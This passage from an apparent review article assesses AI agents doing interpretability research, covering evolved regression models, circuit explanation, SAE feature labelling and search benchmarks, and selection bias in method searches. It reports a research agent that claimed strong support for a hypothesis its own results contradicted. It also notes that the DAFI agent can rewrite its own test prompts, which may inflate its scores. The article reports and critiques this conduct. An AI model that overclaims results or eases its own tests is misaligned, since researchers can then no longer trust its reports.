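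The readability score depends on which language model does the reading. When Singh and colleagues had GPT-5.4 regrade 41 regression models, its scores correlated with GPT-4o's at 0.83, and Claude Haiku 4.5's correlated with GPT-4o's at 0.85. The ranking of the models was therefore fairly stable, though their scores changed. With GPT-5.4 as the reader, the scores of the EBM and TabPFN fell to about zero, and that of another baseline, gradient boosting, fell from 53% to 15%. GPT-5.4 often declined to answer when the text lacked the information, whereas GPT-4o guessed and was sometimes right.

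The least encouraging comparison with a simple baseline came from a whole search that Singh and colleagues ran with GPT-5.4 as the reader. Ordinary least squares, which simply prints a linear equation, passed 69% of the new tests. The most readable of the evolved models they single out passed 73%, a difference of about six questions out of 157, and had the same average rank on prediction. The search therefore barely improved readability alone. It did improve the available trade-offs, because other evolved models in that run were somewhat less readable but predicted better.

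### When the printed text is not the model

Eight of the ten models that Singh and colleagues highlight use a separately designed display. The display makes the models easier to read, but in some cases the printed text describes only part of the model.

HingeEBM is the clearest example. It first fits lines that can bend at chosen points, then trains an EBM to correct the remaining errors. It prints only the first part, simplified to one slope per feature, and labels it "Ridge Regression", which is a different method from either part.

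The researchers fitted HingeEBM to artificial data in which the effect of one feature, $x_2$, changes at zero. Ignoring noise, the true function was

$$y = 2x_0 + 0.5x_1 + f(x_2), \qquad f(x_2) = \begin{cases} 1.5x_2 & \text{if } x_2 > 0 \\ 0.3x_2 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The printed equation was

$$y = 1.9688x_0 + 0.5194x_1 + 1.5351x_2 - 0.1190$$

This is accurate for positive $x_2$. At $x_2 = -1$, with the other features at zero, the true value is −0.3, but the printed equation gives −1.65. The hidden EBM captures the bend, so HingeEBM's predictions should be much closer to the truth than the printed equation is. A person or agent relying on the equation would be wrong about the feature's effect over half of its range.

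SmartAdditive handles the problem better because it prints a single slope only when a straight line closely fits a feature's learned curve. Otherwise, it prints a table of values. On the same data, a closely related version printed a table for $x_2$ that showed the change at zero.

The EBM baseline has no such shortcut and prints all its curves. Giving it a short linear summary would make the comparison fairer and show how much of the gain comes from better models rather than from omitting details. This distinction matters because an explanation that is easy to follow but wrong about the model can be worse than none. The readability tests only partly guard against such explanations, since a rough equation is enough to answer many of their questions.

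### Use in data analysis

Singh and colleagues also tested whether the new models help agents do real data analysis. They gave four agents 13 datasets from BLADE, a benchmark of open-ended data-science questions with reference analyses by human experts. A language model graded each agent's answer for correctness, completeness and clarity.

All four agents did better when their prompt pointed them to the evolved models. GitHub's Copilot agent running Gemini 2.5 Pro improved from 4.36 to 7.52, and Claude Code running Sonnet 4.6 improved from 6.16 to 8.15. On a mortgage dataset, for example, the agents could see from HingeEBM's printed coefficients that gender had a small but non-zero effect. Pointing the agents to two existing packages of interpretable models made little difference, so the improvement probably didn't come from the prompt's emphasis on a package.

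The strongest agent, Codex running GPT-5.3, improved the least, from 8.09 to 8.73 (7.9%). Pointing it to the existing packages alone raised its score by almost 3%. It started near the top of the scale, so either it needed less help or its score had little room to rise.

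## Iterating agents against single-pass analysis of known circuits

An investigation needs a loop only if several rounds of experiments produce better explanations than a single pass over a fixed set of results. Haklay and colleagues compared the two approaches on circuits that other researchers had already explained. Their agent averaged 4.5 rounds and 14.2 tool calls per component, yet it had no consistent advantage over a single pass by the same model. The test could easily have missed an advantage, so the result is weaker evidence against iteration than it seems.

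### How the agent studies one component

The system receives a circuit whose components are already known, along with 20 example prompts, and must work out what each component does. The agent, Claude Opus 4.1, starts with logit-lens output and attention weights for ten of the prompts. It can then request more of both or run activation patching, on the given prompts or on new ones it writes. Its instructions require patching because the other two tools show only correlations.

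Haklay and colleagues show one run on head 9.9 (layer 9, head 9) of GPT-2 Small. The task is indirect object identification (IOI), in which the model reads "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" and should continue with "Mary". In the published analysis, head 9.9 is a name mover, meaning it finds the recipient's name and copies it to the end of the sentence.

The agent first found that the head attended mostly to the person who wasn't giving, with weights such as 0.81 and 0.87, and that the logit lens often gave that person's name a probability above 0.9. It wrote five hypotheses, including that the head might attend to the recipient of a gift, to anyone who isn't acting, or to a name in a certain position. To separate them, the agent wrote prompts with other verbs ("talked to", "listened to"), with the names in reverse order, and with three people, and ran a patching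 test.

The agent concluded that the head picks out the person who isn't acting, and that the head does this for human names but not for companies or celestial bodies. Disabling the head lowered the probability of the right name by 0.08 to 0.16. The agent also claimed that the head carries structural information rather than the name's identity, which is hard to reconcile with the logit-lens evidence that the head promotes one particular name. The final answer therefore still included a doubtful claim after several rounds of sensible experiments.

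Once every component has an explanation, Claude groups the components by function, separately for each word position and without further experiments.

### Six circuits and three scores

The reference explanations come from six published analyses.

| Task | Model | Components | Published groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | GPT-2 Small | 18 heads | 6 |
| IOI | Pythia-160M | 14 heads | 7 |
| Greater-than: end a war in a later year than it began | GPT-2 Small | 8 heads, 4 MLPs | 2 |
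| Acronyms: supply the third letter | GPT-2 Small | 8 heads | 3 |
| Coloured objects: name the colour of a listed object | GPT-2 Medium | 27 heads | 3 |
| Entity tracking: say what is in a given box | LLaMA-7B | 64 heads | 4 |

The one-shot control could not request anything beyond the tool output it was given.

Haklay and colleagues used three scores. For component functionality accuracy, GPT-5 matches the explanation of each component to the published group description that fits it best, and the score is the share of components matched to the right group. Cluster functionality accuracy applies the same test to the descriptions of whole groups. It is the share of correctly matched components in each of the system's groups, averaged over the groups, so a small group counts as much as a large one.

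To compute component assignment accuracy, an algorithm pairs the system's groups with the published ones so that they overlap as much as possible. The score is the share of components that end up in the right group, and the descriptions don't affect it.

The researchers analysed every component three times and grouped each set of explanations five times. Averaged over these runs, both systems scored fairly well but usually did not match the experts perfectly, and neither consistently outscored the other.

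A system can get some of these scores without understanding the circuit. In the greater-than circuit, one published group contains all the attention heads and the other all the MLPs, so sorting components by type would give a perfect assignment score. In entity tracking, 40 of the 64 heads belong to one group, so describing every head as a member of it would give a component score of 62.5%. Both systems can benefit from such shortcuts, which leaves less room for their scores to differ.

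The scores also don't reflect how a system reached its answer or how much detail it found. The single pass described head 9.9 as attending to the "complementary person" when someone acts, which fits the published name-mover group about as well as the agent's description does. The agent's extra finding about companies therefore doesn't raise its score. Haklay and colleagues consider the agent's ability to test and refine hypotheses a key advantage, but they don't measure it.

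### Errors in the published explanations

A disagreement with the published explanation counts as a mistake even when the published explanation is wrong. In their 2024 analysis of the IOI circuit in Pythia-160M, Tigges and colleagues labelled head 2.6 a previous-token head, meaning it attends to the token just before the current one. The agent's experiments didn't consistently show this. When Haklay and colleagues checked 150 examples of general text, the previous token received the most attention in only 42% of cases. The head could still play that role mainly on IOI prompts, but the label is at best incomplete.

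They also examined the 40 "value fetcher" heads in the entity-tracking circuit, which Prakash and colleagues described in 2024 as retrieving the object in the box that the prompt asks about. Across 500 examples, only 12 of the 40 heads attended most strongly to the correct object more than half the time, and one head did so in 2% of cases. For five heads, the logit lens ranked a wrong object first in more than half of the examples.

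A third check was more favorable to the published account. If a head were lowering the correct object's probability, replacing its output with one from another prompt should often raise that probability. For every head, the replacement raised it by at least one percentage point in at most 18% of examples. The heads may therefore retrieve the object as a group, even though many of them don't do so reliably on their own.

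These errors lower the measured accuracy of any system that describes the heads correctly. They don't clearly explain the tie, though, because the single pass also found value fetchers that didn't fit the published description. The errors would lower the agent's score more than the single pass's only if the agent's extra experiments revealed more such exceptions.

### Memory and guesswork

Claude may also have memorized some of the answers. When Haklay and colleagues asked it about the IOI circuit in GPT-2 Small, without giving it experimental results or web access, it named heads and their roles. The printed reply places 16 of the 18 published heads in the right groups and makes two wrong additions. GPT-5, the judge, also reproduced parts of the circuit, but wrongly credited the work to Anthropic.

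This would have been easy to miss from the analyses alone. Claude never said that it recognised the task, and neither system reproduced the published findings perfectly. Claude also mostly avoided the original paper's terms, though the single-pass analysis of head 9.9 used the phrase "name mover".

Claude can also guess how a circuit works from the task. It repeatedly said that it didn't recognise the entity-tracking circuit, but it still proposed a mechanism similar to the published one, in which early heads link objects to boxes and later heads find the right box and copy its contents. A model that can infer the heads' likely roles this way may not need many experiments to match a short list of published groups of heads.

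To see how much the systems relied on evidence, Haklay and colleagues corrupted the tool outputs on the IOI task. They shuffled each result and mixed it with the original:

$$(1-\alpha)\cdot \text{original} + \alpha\cdot \text{shuffled}$$

The evidence is intact at $\alpha = 0$ and fully scrambled at $\alpha = 1$. Accuracy barely changed at moderate noise levels but fell sharply for both systems above $\alpha = 0.7$, so neither was simply reproducing the paper from memory.

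The stability at moderate noise is harder to interpret. Suppose a head gives the right name an attention weight of 0.87. At $\alpha = 0.6$, that name keeps at least 0.35, while the shuffled copy gives some other word about 0.52, so the largest weight on a single prompt is usually on the wrong word. But if the shuffling differs between prompts, the false weights land on different words while the true one stays on the right name. A model could then find the pattern by carefully comparing ten prompts, and more easily if it already remembered the answer. The sharp fall at high noise doesn't rule out memory either, because scrambled results may cause a model to abandon an answer it remembers. Giving Claude only the task and the component's name, with no results, would be a cleaner test of how well it can do from memory and guesswork alone.

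Memorisation makes both systems look better at interpretability than they are. It can also hide the benefit of iteration, because the single-pass system starts with many of the same answers as the iterating agent.

Remembering a published result may also lead an agent to ignore its own results. *The Story is Not the Science* (Bai, Baumgartner and colleagues, 2026) describes a research agent that tried to replicate the IOI analysis. The agent reported strong support for the hypothesis, although its circuit retained −4.2% of the model's original performance. The negative sign means that, on average, the circuit alone slightly favoured the wrong name. Bai and colleagues suspect that the agent remembered the published conclusion.

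They caught this with an evaluation agent that reruns a project's code and checks its claims against the results. Its judgements agreed with human experts' more than 80% of the time, compared with about 45% on average for versions that couldn't see or run the code. Such an evaluator could credit an agent for sound experiments that a comparison of final answers would miss. However, the human experts also wrote the paper, and only one of them reviewed each project.

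### Swapping components that share a job

Haklay and colleagues propose a test that needs no published explanation. If two attention heads do the same job, exchanging them should hardly affect the model. The test treats a head as two parts. The KQ part determines which words the head attends to, and the OV part determines what information it passes on. For every pair of heads in a circuit, the researchers swap each part separately and compare the model's next-word probabilities before and after, using 40 prompts. The distance between heads $h_1$ and $h_2$ is

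$$\mathrm{dist}(h_1,h_2)=\frac{1}{2}\left(\sqrt{\mathrm{JSD}_{KQ}(h_1,h_2)}+\sqrt{\mathrm{JSD}_{OV}(h_1,h_2)}\right)$$

where JSD is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ. A silhouette score then measures how well a grouping fits these distances. If $a$ is a head's average distance to the others in its group and $b$ is its average distance to the nearest other group, its score is

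$$s=\frac{b-a}{\max(a,b)}$$

The score ranges from −1 to 1 and is high when heads are close to their own group and far from the rest. The table gives the averages, with the variation between runs for the two systems.

| Circuit | Random groups | Published groups | Agent | Single pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IOI, GPT-2 Small | −0.28 | 0.21 | 0.03 ± 0.09 | −0.08 ± 0.13 |
| IOI, Pythia-160M | −0.24 | 0.10 | 0.07 ± 0.10 | 0.00 ± 0.08 |
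| Acronyms | −0.18 | 0.16 | −0.02 ± 0.17 | 0.00 ± 0.10 |
| Coloured objects | −0.28 | 0.02 | 0.01 ± 0.07 | 0.02 ± 0.05 |
| Entity tracking | −0.24 | 0.17 | −0.13 ± 0.02 | −0.09 ± 0.02 |

The published groups beat random ones on every circuit, so the test evidently detects something real. The agent's average is higher than the single pass's on the two IOI circuits and lower on the other three. Most of the differences are small compared with the variation between runs, and the clearest difference, on entity tracking, favours the single pass. This test doesn't use the published explanations to score the two systems, so errors in those explanations can't fully account for the tie.

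Groupings with better silhouette scores tended to agree more with the published groups. The rank correlation was 0.74 for IOI in GPT-2 Small and between 0.32 and 0.51 for three other circuits, but only 0.03 for IOI in Pythia-160M. Four of the seven published groups in Pythia contain a single head, and single-head groups get a silhouette score of zero by convention, so the score is less informative for that circuit.

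The test measures only whether a system groups the right heads together. A system could group them perfectly and still describe every group's job wrongly, and one that had memorised the published groups would score well. The distance also depends on how much the heads matter, so swapping two heads with little influence changes it little, even if their jobs are different. The test covers only attention heads, and there is no result for the greater-than circuit, presumably because its heads form a single published group. Haklay and colleagues describe the test as a proof of concept.

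### Circuits with known roles

Iteration looks somewhat better on circuits that agents are unlikely to have memorised. *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* uses 84 small transformers, trained so that their components carry out the steps of known programs, such as computing the fraction of tokens so far that are "x". The researchers could therefore derive the true role of each of the 163 components from the program. They left out the IOI task because agents might remember it.

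Their agent, HYVE, tries up to three hypotheses per component and tests each by intervening on the model. In one experiment, the researchers removed the testing and accepted the first hypothesis. In the table, task accuracy is the share of circuits whose overall task HYVE described correctly. Description quality is a score from 0 to 1 for the explanations of single components.

| Model running HYVE | Task accuracy, full loop | Task accuracy, no testing | Description quality, full loop | Description quality, no testing |
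|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.63 | 0.60 | 0.46 | 0.45 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.75 | 0.65 | 0.58 | 0.51 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.83 | 0.69 | 0.59 | 0.53 |
| Qwen3 Coder 30B | 0.25 | 0.24 | 0.25 | 0.24 |

Testing improved every score, by 1 to 14 points for task accuracy and 1 to 7 points for description quality. The smallest gains could be noise, since one point of task accuracy is less than one circuit, but Gemini's 14-point gain equals about 12 circuits. The full loop also runs more code and makes more model calls, so the gain comes from testing, revision and extra computation together.

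The gain also depends on whether the agent can carry out its tests. Human raters scored the test plans for a sample of 17 components and rated GPT-5.4's highest, at 1.71 out of 2, but only 52% of its code runs worked across the whole benchmark. Claude Sonnet 4.6's plans scored 1.24, and 93% of its code runs worked. Haklay and colleagues' agent called ready-made tools instead of writing its own analysis code, so coding errors are less likely to explain its lack of an advantage.

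Agents can still guess the answer when a circuit is new. The researchers also gave 31 of the tasks to Claude Code without HYVE's fixed procedure, using Claude Sonnet 4.6 in both systems. Claude Code described the overall task correctly just as often, at 76.7%, but it intervened on the model in only 15 cases. In 12 it relied on observation alone, and in the other 4 it worked out the task from the example inputs and outputs without loading the model. HYVE was better at describing the roles of individual components, which are harder to guess from the examples.

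A final test used a circuit for adding three numbers in Llama-3-8B, a normally trained language model. Mamidanna and colleagues published the circuit in 2025, after the stated training cutoffs of the three closed models tested. HYVE explained 8 of its 10 components correctly with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 6 with GPT-5.4. With Gemini 3.1 Pro, which had the best task accuracy on the small transformers, it explained only 1, often because it treated a suggestive logit-lens result as causal evidence. On this circuit, the researchers did not run a version of HYVE without testing, so they did not measure how much the loop helps on a normally trained model.

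## Agents that find and explain sparse autoencoder features

On known circuits, iterating agents had no consistent advantage over a single pass. SAE features should suit iterating agents better because an explanation of a feature is easy to test. If a feature is supposed to detect French, an agent can write French and English sentences, run them through the model and read the feature's activation.

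Three studies from 2026 gave agents existing sparse autoencoders for Google's Gemma 2 models. The agents corrected some bad explanations and found many good features, but none of the studies cleanly separates the benefit of iteration from the benefit of extra evidence and computation.

### Choosing features, then explaining them

Marin-Llobet and Ferrando (2026), in *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents*, built InterpAgent, in which a supervising agent directs two others. The first, FeatureFinder, takes prompts sorted into groups, such as languages, and records how strongly every SAE feature fires on each prompt. It clusters the prompts by their activations and uses a rank-sum test to find features that fire more on one group than on the rest. A feature must also pass a threshold of 0.3 on Cohen's d, the difference between two groups' mean activations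 divided by their pooled standard deviation:

$$d = \frac{\bar a^{+} - \bar a^{-}}{s_{\mathrm{pooled}}}$$

A language model then screens the candidates and rejects nearly all of them. It kept 30 of 753 for Germanic languages and 6 of 3,394 for Semitic ones.

The agent runs this search as a fixed statistical procedure, similar to ranking features by a difference of means. Marin-Llobet and Ferrando compared their clustering step with other clustering methods, but they did not compare the full procedure with a plain difference-of-means or gradient ranking. The user already supplies the groups, so the clustering may add little.

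The surviving features fired more on their own category than on random prompts, as expected, since FeatureFinder had selected them for that. A better check used a small model trained on Python code, in which other researchers had identified by hand four neurons responsible for closing quotation marks. FeatureFinder recovered two of them. One of the two it missed fires on both single and double quotes, so that neuron could not have separated those groups.

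The second agent, FeatureExplainer, starts with a label that a language model wrote in one pass from the texts that activate the feature most. It then writes 12 prompts that should activate the feature and 12 similar ones that should not, runs them and scores the label on seven measures. It looks at the weakest scores, revises the label and repeats the test. In the main experiment, it made up to four revisions.

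### One label, tested and revised

Feature 9004 in layer 0 is a best-case example of the loop. Its one-pass label described it as detecting expressions of knowledge and understanding, especially about technology and troubleshooting. When FeatureExplainer tested this label, the prompts predicted to activate the feature activated it no more than the controls did (Cohen's d = 0.00).

Unlike the first, the revised labels described the activating texts as informal French. The best one specified discussions of technology, troubleshooting and online communication, and had a d of 2.53.

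The same example shows how noisy the test is. Another revision, with almost the same wording, had a d of −0.72, meaning its predicted prompts activated the feature less than the controls did. Every revision kept the reference to technology, and none of the published scores shows whether French sentences about cooking would activate the feature just as well.

### Why an 80% win rate may mean no gain

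Marin-Llobet and Ferrando report how often a refined label ranked above the one-pass label on the seven measures combined. The same language model wrote both kinds of label.

| Model writing the labels | Features | One-pass label ranked best | A refined label ranked best |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 1,600 | 36.6% | 63.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 300 | 20.8% | 79.2% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 60 | 16.7% | 83.3% |

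They conclude that refinement consistently beats the one-pass label, but they compare that one label with as many as four refined ones. If all five were equally good and their scores varied independently, a refined label would score highest 80% of the time. Gemini's refined labels won at almost exactly that rate, Claude's won on only two more features than that rate would give, and GPT-4o mini's won much less often.

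The refined labels often resemble one another, however, so their scores may rise and fall together. If their scores were identical, a refined label would beat the first label only half the time by chance. The win rates are therefore compatible with a real gain but don't establish one. Comparing the first label directly with the last would be more informative.

Marin-Llobet and Ferrando also did not control for computation. Refinement used 13 model calls per feature instead of one, and 23 times as many tokens. They did not test having the model write five labels in one pass and using the same seven measures to pick the best.

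The measures have some problems. Four of the seven rely on a language model's predictions or ratings, including one that asks the model to rate the label out of ten. Two others, Cohen's d and a t-test, measure the same difference in activations, so that difference counts twice in the ranking.

### What activates a feature and what it does

A label based on activating texts describes what activates a feature but not how the feature affects the model's output. *From Input to Output* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a feature that fires on "cat" and makes words such as "cute" and "lovely" more likely. The paper's agent, DAFI, writes separate explanations of what activates a feature, what the feature promotes, and how the two are connected.

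DAFI used DeepSeek-V4-Pro to study SAEs for Gemma-2-2B. Its loop works as follows:

1. It collects text that activates the feature, writes an input explanation, and tests it on prompts that should activate the feature and on closely related ones that should not.
2. It amplifies the feature in texts where the feature is already active, records which next tokens become more or less likely, and writes an output explanation.
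3. It explains the connection, and a language-model judge rates this from 1 to 5.
4. It checks which scores are too low, revises the part responsible and reruns the steps that depend on it.
5. It stops when every score passes, when further repairs stop helping or after ten rounds, and keeps the best round.

The input score is the harmonic mean of the success rates on the two kinds of prompt. For the output score, let $\Delta(v)$ be the change in token $v$'s logit. The sets $T^+$ and $T^-$ contain the tokens with the largest increases and decreases, and $m_v$ is 1 if the judge says that the explanation covers token $v$ and 0 otherwise:

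$$S_{\mathrm{out}} = \frac{\sum_{v\in T^+} m_v\,\Delta(v) - \sum_{v\in T^-} m_v\,|\Delta(v)|}{\sum_{v\in T^+}\Delta(v)}$$

The subtraction penalises vague explanations that also cover tokens the feature suppresses.

The table compares DAFI's first pass with its final explanations for 250 features.

| Measure | First pass | After refinement |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts that should activate the feature and did | 86.6% | 94.1% |
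| Related prompts that should not and did not | 80.2% | 92.6% |
| Output score | 32.5% | 69.5% |
| Connection, rated 1 to 5 | 3.0 | 4.0 |
| Features that pass every test | 8% | 80% |

Liu and colleagues also compared DAFI with other methods on 100 of these features. DAFI had an output score of 66.7%, compared with 27.8% for Token Change, which describes a feature's output effects in one pass. DAFI's input score was 91.4%, compared with 78.3% for *SAGE* (2025), which also works in a loop. *SAGE* uses separate language models to propose explanations, design test texts, analyse the activations and decide whether to accept or revise each explanation. DAFI's first pass scored 82.1% on what appear to be the same features, so almost four points of its 13-point lead over *SAGE* came before any refinement.

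### Does iteration explain DAFI's gains?

The rise from 8% to 80% is much larger than any gain from iteration on circuits, but iteration alone may not explain all of it. Later rounds also add evidence and computation, and DAFI chooses its best round using the same scores it reports.

DAFI can also change the test. When too few prompts activate the feature, one of its standard repairs is to narrow the explanation and write new prompts. When the output score is low, it can replace the texts in which it amplifies the feature. Most research loops prevent such changes by freezing the metric. New prompts are reasonable for a narrower explanation, but they may be easier. Testing the first and last explanations on fresh prompts from an independent writer would show how much of the gain comes from a better explanation.

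The closest thing to an equal-budget comparison used Claude Code, also running DeepSeek-V4-Pro, on 25 features. Claude Code had the same nine-step pipeline and could run up to ten rounds. When it could start a new round only while below DAFI's usual token use, 2 features passed every test. Without that limit, 19 passed, but Claude Code used about 17 times as many tokens per feature as DAFI. DAFI's targeted repairs seem to use computation efficiently, but Claude Code also iterates, so this compares two loops.

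Another experiment varied what DAFI had learned from earlier features, which it saves as written "skills" describing successful repairs. On 50 held-out features, the share passing every test rose from 58% with no saved skills to 92% after DAFI had worked on 120 other features. The average number of rounds fell from 4.00 to 2.42. The experiment isolates the effect of experience better than that of iteration, and it shows that better explanations don't necessarily need more rounds.

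The best evidence for choosing experiments one at a time comes from a single case. For feature 3450 in layer 18, DAFI tried each of 255,994 vocabulary tokens on its own, and none activated the feature. It then put "Despite" before each token, and 39 of them activated the feature, including "soundness" and "flawless". A fixed scan of single tokens would have missed this pattern, though a large enough collection of ordinary text might have revealed it.

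A language-model judge sets the connection score and decides which tokens count towards the output score. When GPT-5.6 Sol regraded the explanations, its pass decisions matched the judge's 87.1% of the time for output and 80.4% for the connection. Two of the paper's authors rated 40 connections without seeing the judge's scores and agreed with 95.0% and 92.5% of its decisions. The judge is therefore fairly consistent with other raters, but a plausible connection may not describe how the model works. The share of features that pass every test also depends heavily on the pass mark, and would be only 16.4% if the connection had to score 5 instead of 4.

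### Finding one feature among 131,072

In InterpAgent and DAFI, researchers mostly graded their own agents. *SAEScientist-Bench* (Tan, He and colleagues, 2026) gave ten agents the same 20 search tasks. Each task names a concept, such as Portuguese or tax filing, and a layer of Gemma-2-9B-IT. The agent must search an SAE with 131,072 features for the one that best represents the concept.

The agent writes contrasting texts, such as a sentence in Portuguese, its Spanish translation and an English sentence about Portugal. A tool returns the most active features for each text or measures candidate features that the agent names. The agent can revise its texts and candidates any number of times within an hour, then submits one feature. The researchers test steering only after the submission, so the agent never sees its effect. Steering means adding the feature's direction to the model's internal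 state while the model writes.

They score the choice in three stages:

$$\mathrm{Rank} = 100\cdot\frac{2r_{\mathrm{ref}}}{r_f + r_{\mathrm{ref}}}, \qquad \mathrm{Activation} = 100\cdot\max(0,\,2\,\mathrm{AUROC}-1)$$

$$\mathrm{Steering} = 100\cdot\max\left(0,\,\frac{T_f - \max(T_{\mathrm{base}},T_{\mathrm{random}})}{4}\right)$$

Here $r_f$ is the chosen feature's average position when all features are sorted by activation on texts that express the concept, and $r_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the same figure for a reference feature. AUROC measures how well the feature separates those texts from controls. $T_f$ is a 0-to-4 rating of how strongly the concept appears in steered answers, and the other two terms are the same rating without steering and with steering in a random direction.

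The researchers took reference features from Neuronpedia, a public online catalogue of SAE features, or selected their own. The table gives averages over three runs, and the overall score is the mean of the three stage scores.

| Agent | Rank | Activation | Steering | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference features | 100.0 | 98.9 | 57.8 | 85.6 |
| Kimi K3 | 74.3 | 92.9 | 30.3 | 65.8 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 75.4 | 91.9 | 29.0 | 65.4 |
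| Claude Sonnet 5 | 73.5 | 92.0 | 29.7 | 65.0 |
| Grok 4.6 | 67.2 | 90.1 | 31.5 | 62.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 70.3 | 90.9 | 26.6 | 62.6 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 69.5 | 86.8 | 22.4 | 59.6 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 51.7 | 90.0 | 30.2 | 57.3 |
| GPT-5.5 | 55.6 | 84.2 | 23.2 | 54.3 |
| GLM-5.2 | 47.7 | 84.9 | 24.3 | 52.3 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 46.9 | 83.4 | 20.5 | 50.3 |

The top three agents score too closely to rank, given the variation between runs. All the agents come much closer to the reference on Activation than on Steering. But the reference has an unfair advantage on Activation, because the researchers had used the evaluation texts to check most of the reference features.

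Agents that searched longer did not clearly make better choices. On average, Gemini 3.8 Flash asked for candidates 7.2 times per task and tested them 13.5 times. Kimi K3 asked 1.7 times and tested 3.2 times, but scored six points higher overall. The agents run on different models, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of longer searches. Limiting the same agent to different numbers of tests would measure that effect directly.

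### A candidate that failed on "copycat"

In the task about cats, Claude Opus 5's first candidate feature fired at 32.92 on a sentence about a cat asleep on a windowsill, slightly above the reference feature's 30.96. Opus 5 then tested phrases that contain the letters "cat" but aren't about the animal. The first candidate fired at 44.00 on "copycat killer" and 24.54 on "catalytic converter", compared with 1.27 and 0.00 for the reference feature. Another candidate responded to whiskers and pouncing but only weakly to purring. Opus 5 rejected both candidates and submitted the reference feature.

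Tan and colleagues conclude that the first candidate only detects the letters "cat", but their other records make this doubtful. The same feature number appears in the same layer in Kimi K3's search for Portuguese, where it fired at 35.33 on an English passage about a market and 39.75 on the Spanish translation. Neither passage contains "cat", so the feature apparently responds to much more than those letters. Opus 5 was right to reject it, but contrasting prompts can rule out only the alternatives an agent thinks to test.

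Agents also misread results that should have ruled a feature out. In one search for a Portuguese feature, Opus 5 submitted one that fired more on its English control (4.50) than on the Portuguese text (3.81).

### Why steering is the hardest stage

A feature can correlate with a concept without controlling whether the model produces it. Steering uses a feature's decoder direction, not the encoder weights that detect the feature. SAE training does not require that adding more of the decoder direction make the model write about whatever activated the feature.

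In DAFI's results, 70.7% of 215 features with good explanations of both input and output did not express the same concept in both. One feature fired on mentions of tourism and promoted destinations such as Malibu. Another fired on "progress" and promoted British forms such as "whilst", so amplifying it is a poor way to make a model discuss progress.

In one example from the benchmark, the reference feature for real estate listings separated them from controls perfectly but had a Steering score of only 39.4. Several agents chose a feature that detected listings slightly less well, with an AUROC of 0.917, but had a Steering score of 90.0. An agent that sees only activations cannot discover this difference in steering.

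Tan and colleagues also use Portuguese as an example, because the features that Opus 5, Sonnet 5, Grok 4.6 and others chose had no steering effect. That example is less convincing because the agents had chosen poor detectors. Based on the published activations, those features' Activation scores were only about 40 to 46.

Part of the steering gap may come from the test itself. The researchers tuned each alternative feature's steering strength on five prompts, normally requiring all five outputs to remain coherent, while the reference features kept preset strengths.

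GPT-4o rates how strongly each answer expresses the concept, without being told which answer was steered. It should be reliable at recognising Portuguese, but less so at deciding whether an answer contains "portfolio allocation". Tan and colleagues list human checks and additional judges as future improvements. A feature can also get a high Steering score while making the answers worse. The real estate feature with a score of 90.0 made 32.5% of outputs incoherent or severely repetitive, and its answers averaged 1.1 out of 4 for following the original instruction.

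The benchmark's main results include no simple automatic baseline. A difference-of-means method could compare every feature's average activation on one set of target and control texts and submit the feature with the largest gap. Gradient ranking could estimate which features most affect the output, which is more relevant to steering. Without such baselines, we can't tell from an Activation score of 93 whether an agent's search was necessary.

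Liu and colleagues tested whether evidence about outputs helps to choose features for steering. They used 500 concept-feature pairs from AxBench, a benchmark on which simple baselines reportedly outperform SAEs. Filtering the features with DAFI's explanations raised the steering score, averaged across filtering levels, by 23.2% over the unfiltered score of 0.140, which is low on AxBench's scale. They kept the steering method fixed and did not compare the selected features with a difference-of-means direction, so DAFI may have found better SAE features without finding a better way to steer.

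## How much apparent gain comes from picking the best of many noisy scores

A method search tries many variants and keeps the one with the highest score. Part of any score is luck, so picking the highest favours lucky variants. The winner's score therefore tends to overstate its quality, even when the scoring is fair. This selection bias, also called the winner's curse, can make a search look successful when it found no real improvement.

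### The best of 78 equal variants

Suppose that a search produces $n$ variants that are all equally good, and that each score differs from the true value by independent, normally distributed noise with standard deviation $s$. The expected false gain is

$$E[\text{best score}] - \text{true value} = s\,m_n, \qquad m_n = \int_{-\infty}^{\infty} x\,n\,\varphi(x)\,\Phi(x)^{n-1}\,dx$$

where $\varphi$ and $\Phi$ are the density and cumulative distribution of a standard normal variable, and $m_n$ is the expected largest of $n$ draws from it. It is about 1.5 for 10 variants, 2.4 for 78 (the number of versions in the Pando search) and 3.5 for 2,500 (roughly the number of architectures in the probe search). Because $m_n$ grows so slowly, the noise in each score usually matters more than the number of variants.

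For illustration, if the noise is 3 points, the best of 78 equal variants will look about 7 points better than it is, and if the noise is 0.5 points, it will look about 1.2 points better. A real search departs from the assumptions because later versions build on earlier ones and the agent may score some versions several times and others once. Retesting a leading version tends to expose a lucky score. If the loop never retests it, better versions may fail to beat that score.

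Noise also leads a search to choose worse variants. Suppose that the variants' true quality varies with standard deviation $\tau$. The winner's expected true lead over the average variant is then

$$m_n\,\frac{\tau^2}{\sqrt{\tau^2+s^2}}$$

With $\tau$ at 1 point and noise at 3 points, the best of 78 variants appears to lead the average by 7.6 points, but its real lead is about 0.8. Reducing the noise to 0.5 points shrinks the apparent lead to 2.7 points but raises the real lead to about 2.2.

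### Noise in the Pando and probe searches

When Claude Code ran the same interpretability agent twice on Pando's quick set, it scored 83.5% and then 77.3%. Zhong and colleagues attribute the difference to randomness in GPT's responses. A difference this large can easily arise with only four models, because GPT-5.1 writes one rule for each model and that rule decides all 90 predictions. If GPT-5.1 finds the right rule for one model in the first run but misses it in the second, and accuracy on that model drops by 25 points, the average falls by more than 6 points. The three individually reported gains in that search were 0.6 to 0.8 points.

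Moving to the 40-model calibration set should cut this noise to about a third, and repeated rounds cut it further. The final agent's calibration score was 83.4 ± 0.5%. That range is much narrower than the 3 to 4 points either side for 80 models, so it presumably covers only the variation between reruns on the same 40 models, not the luck of which models were in the set.

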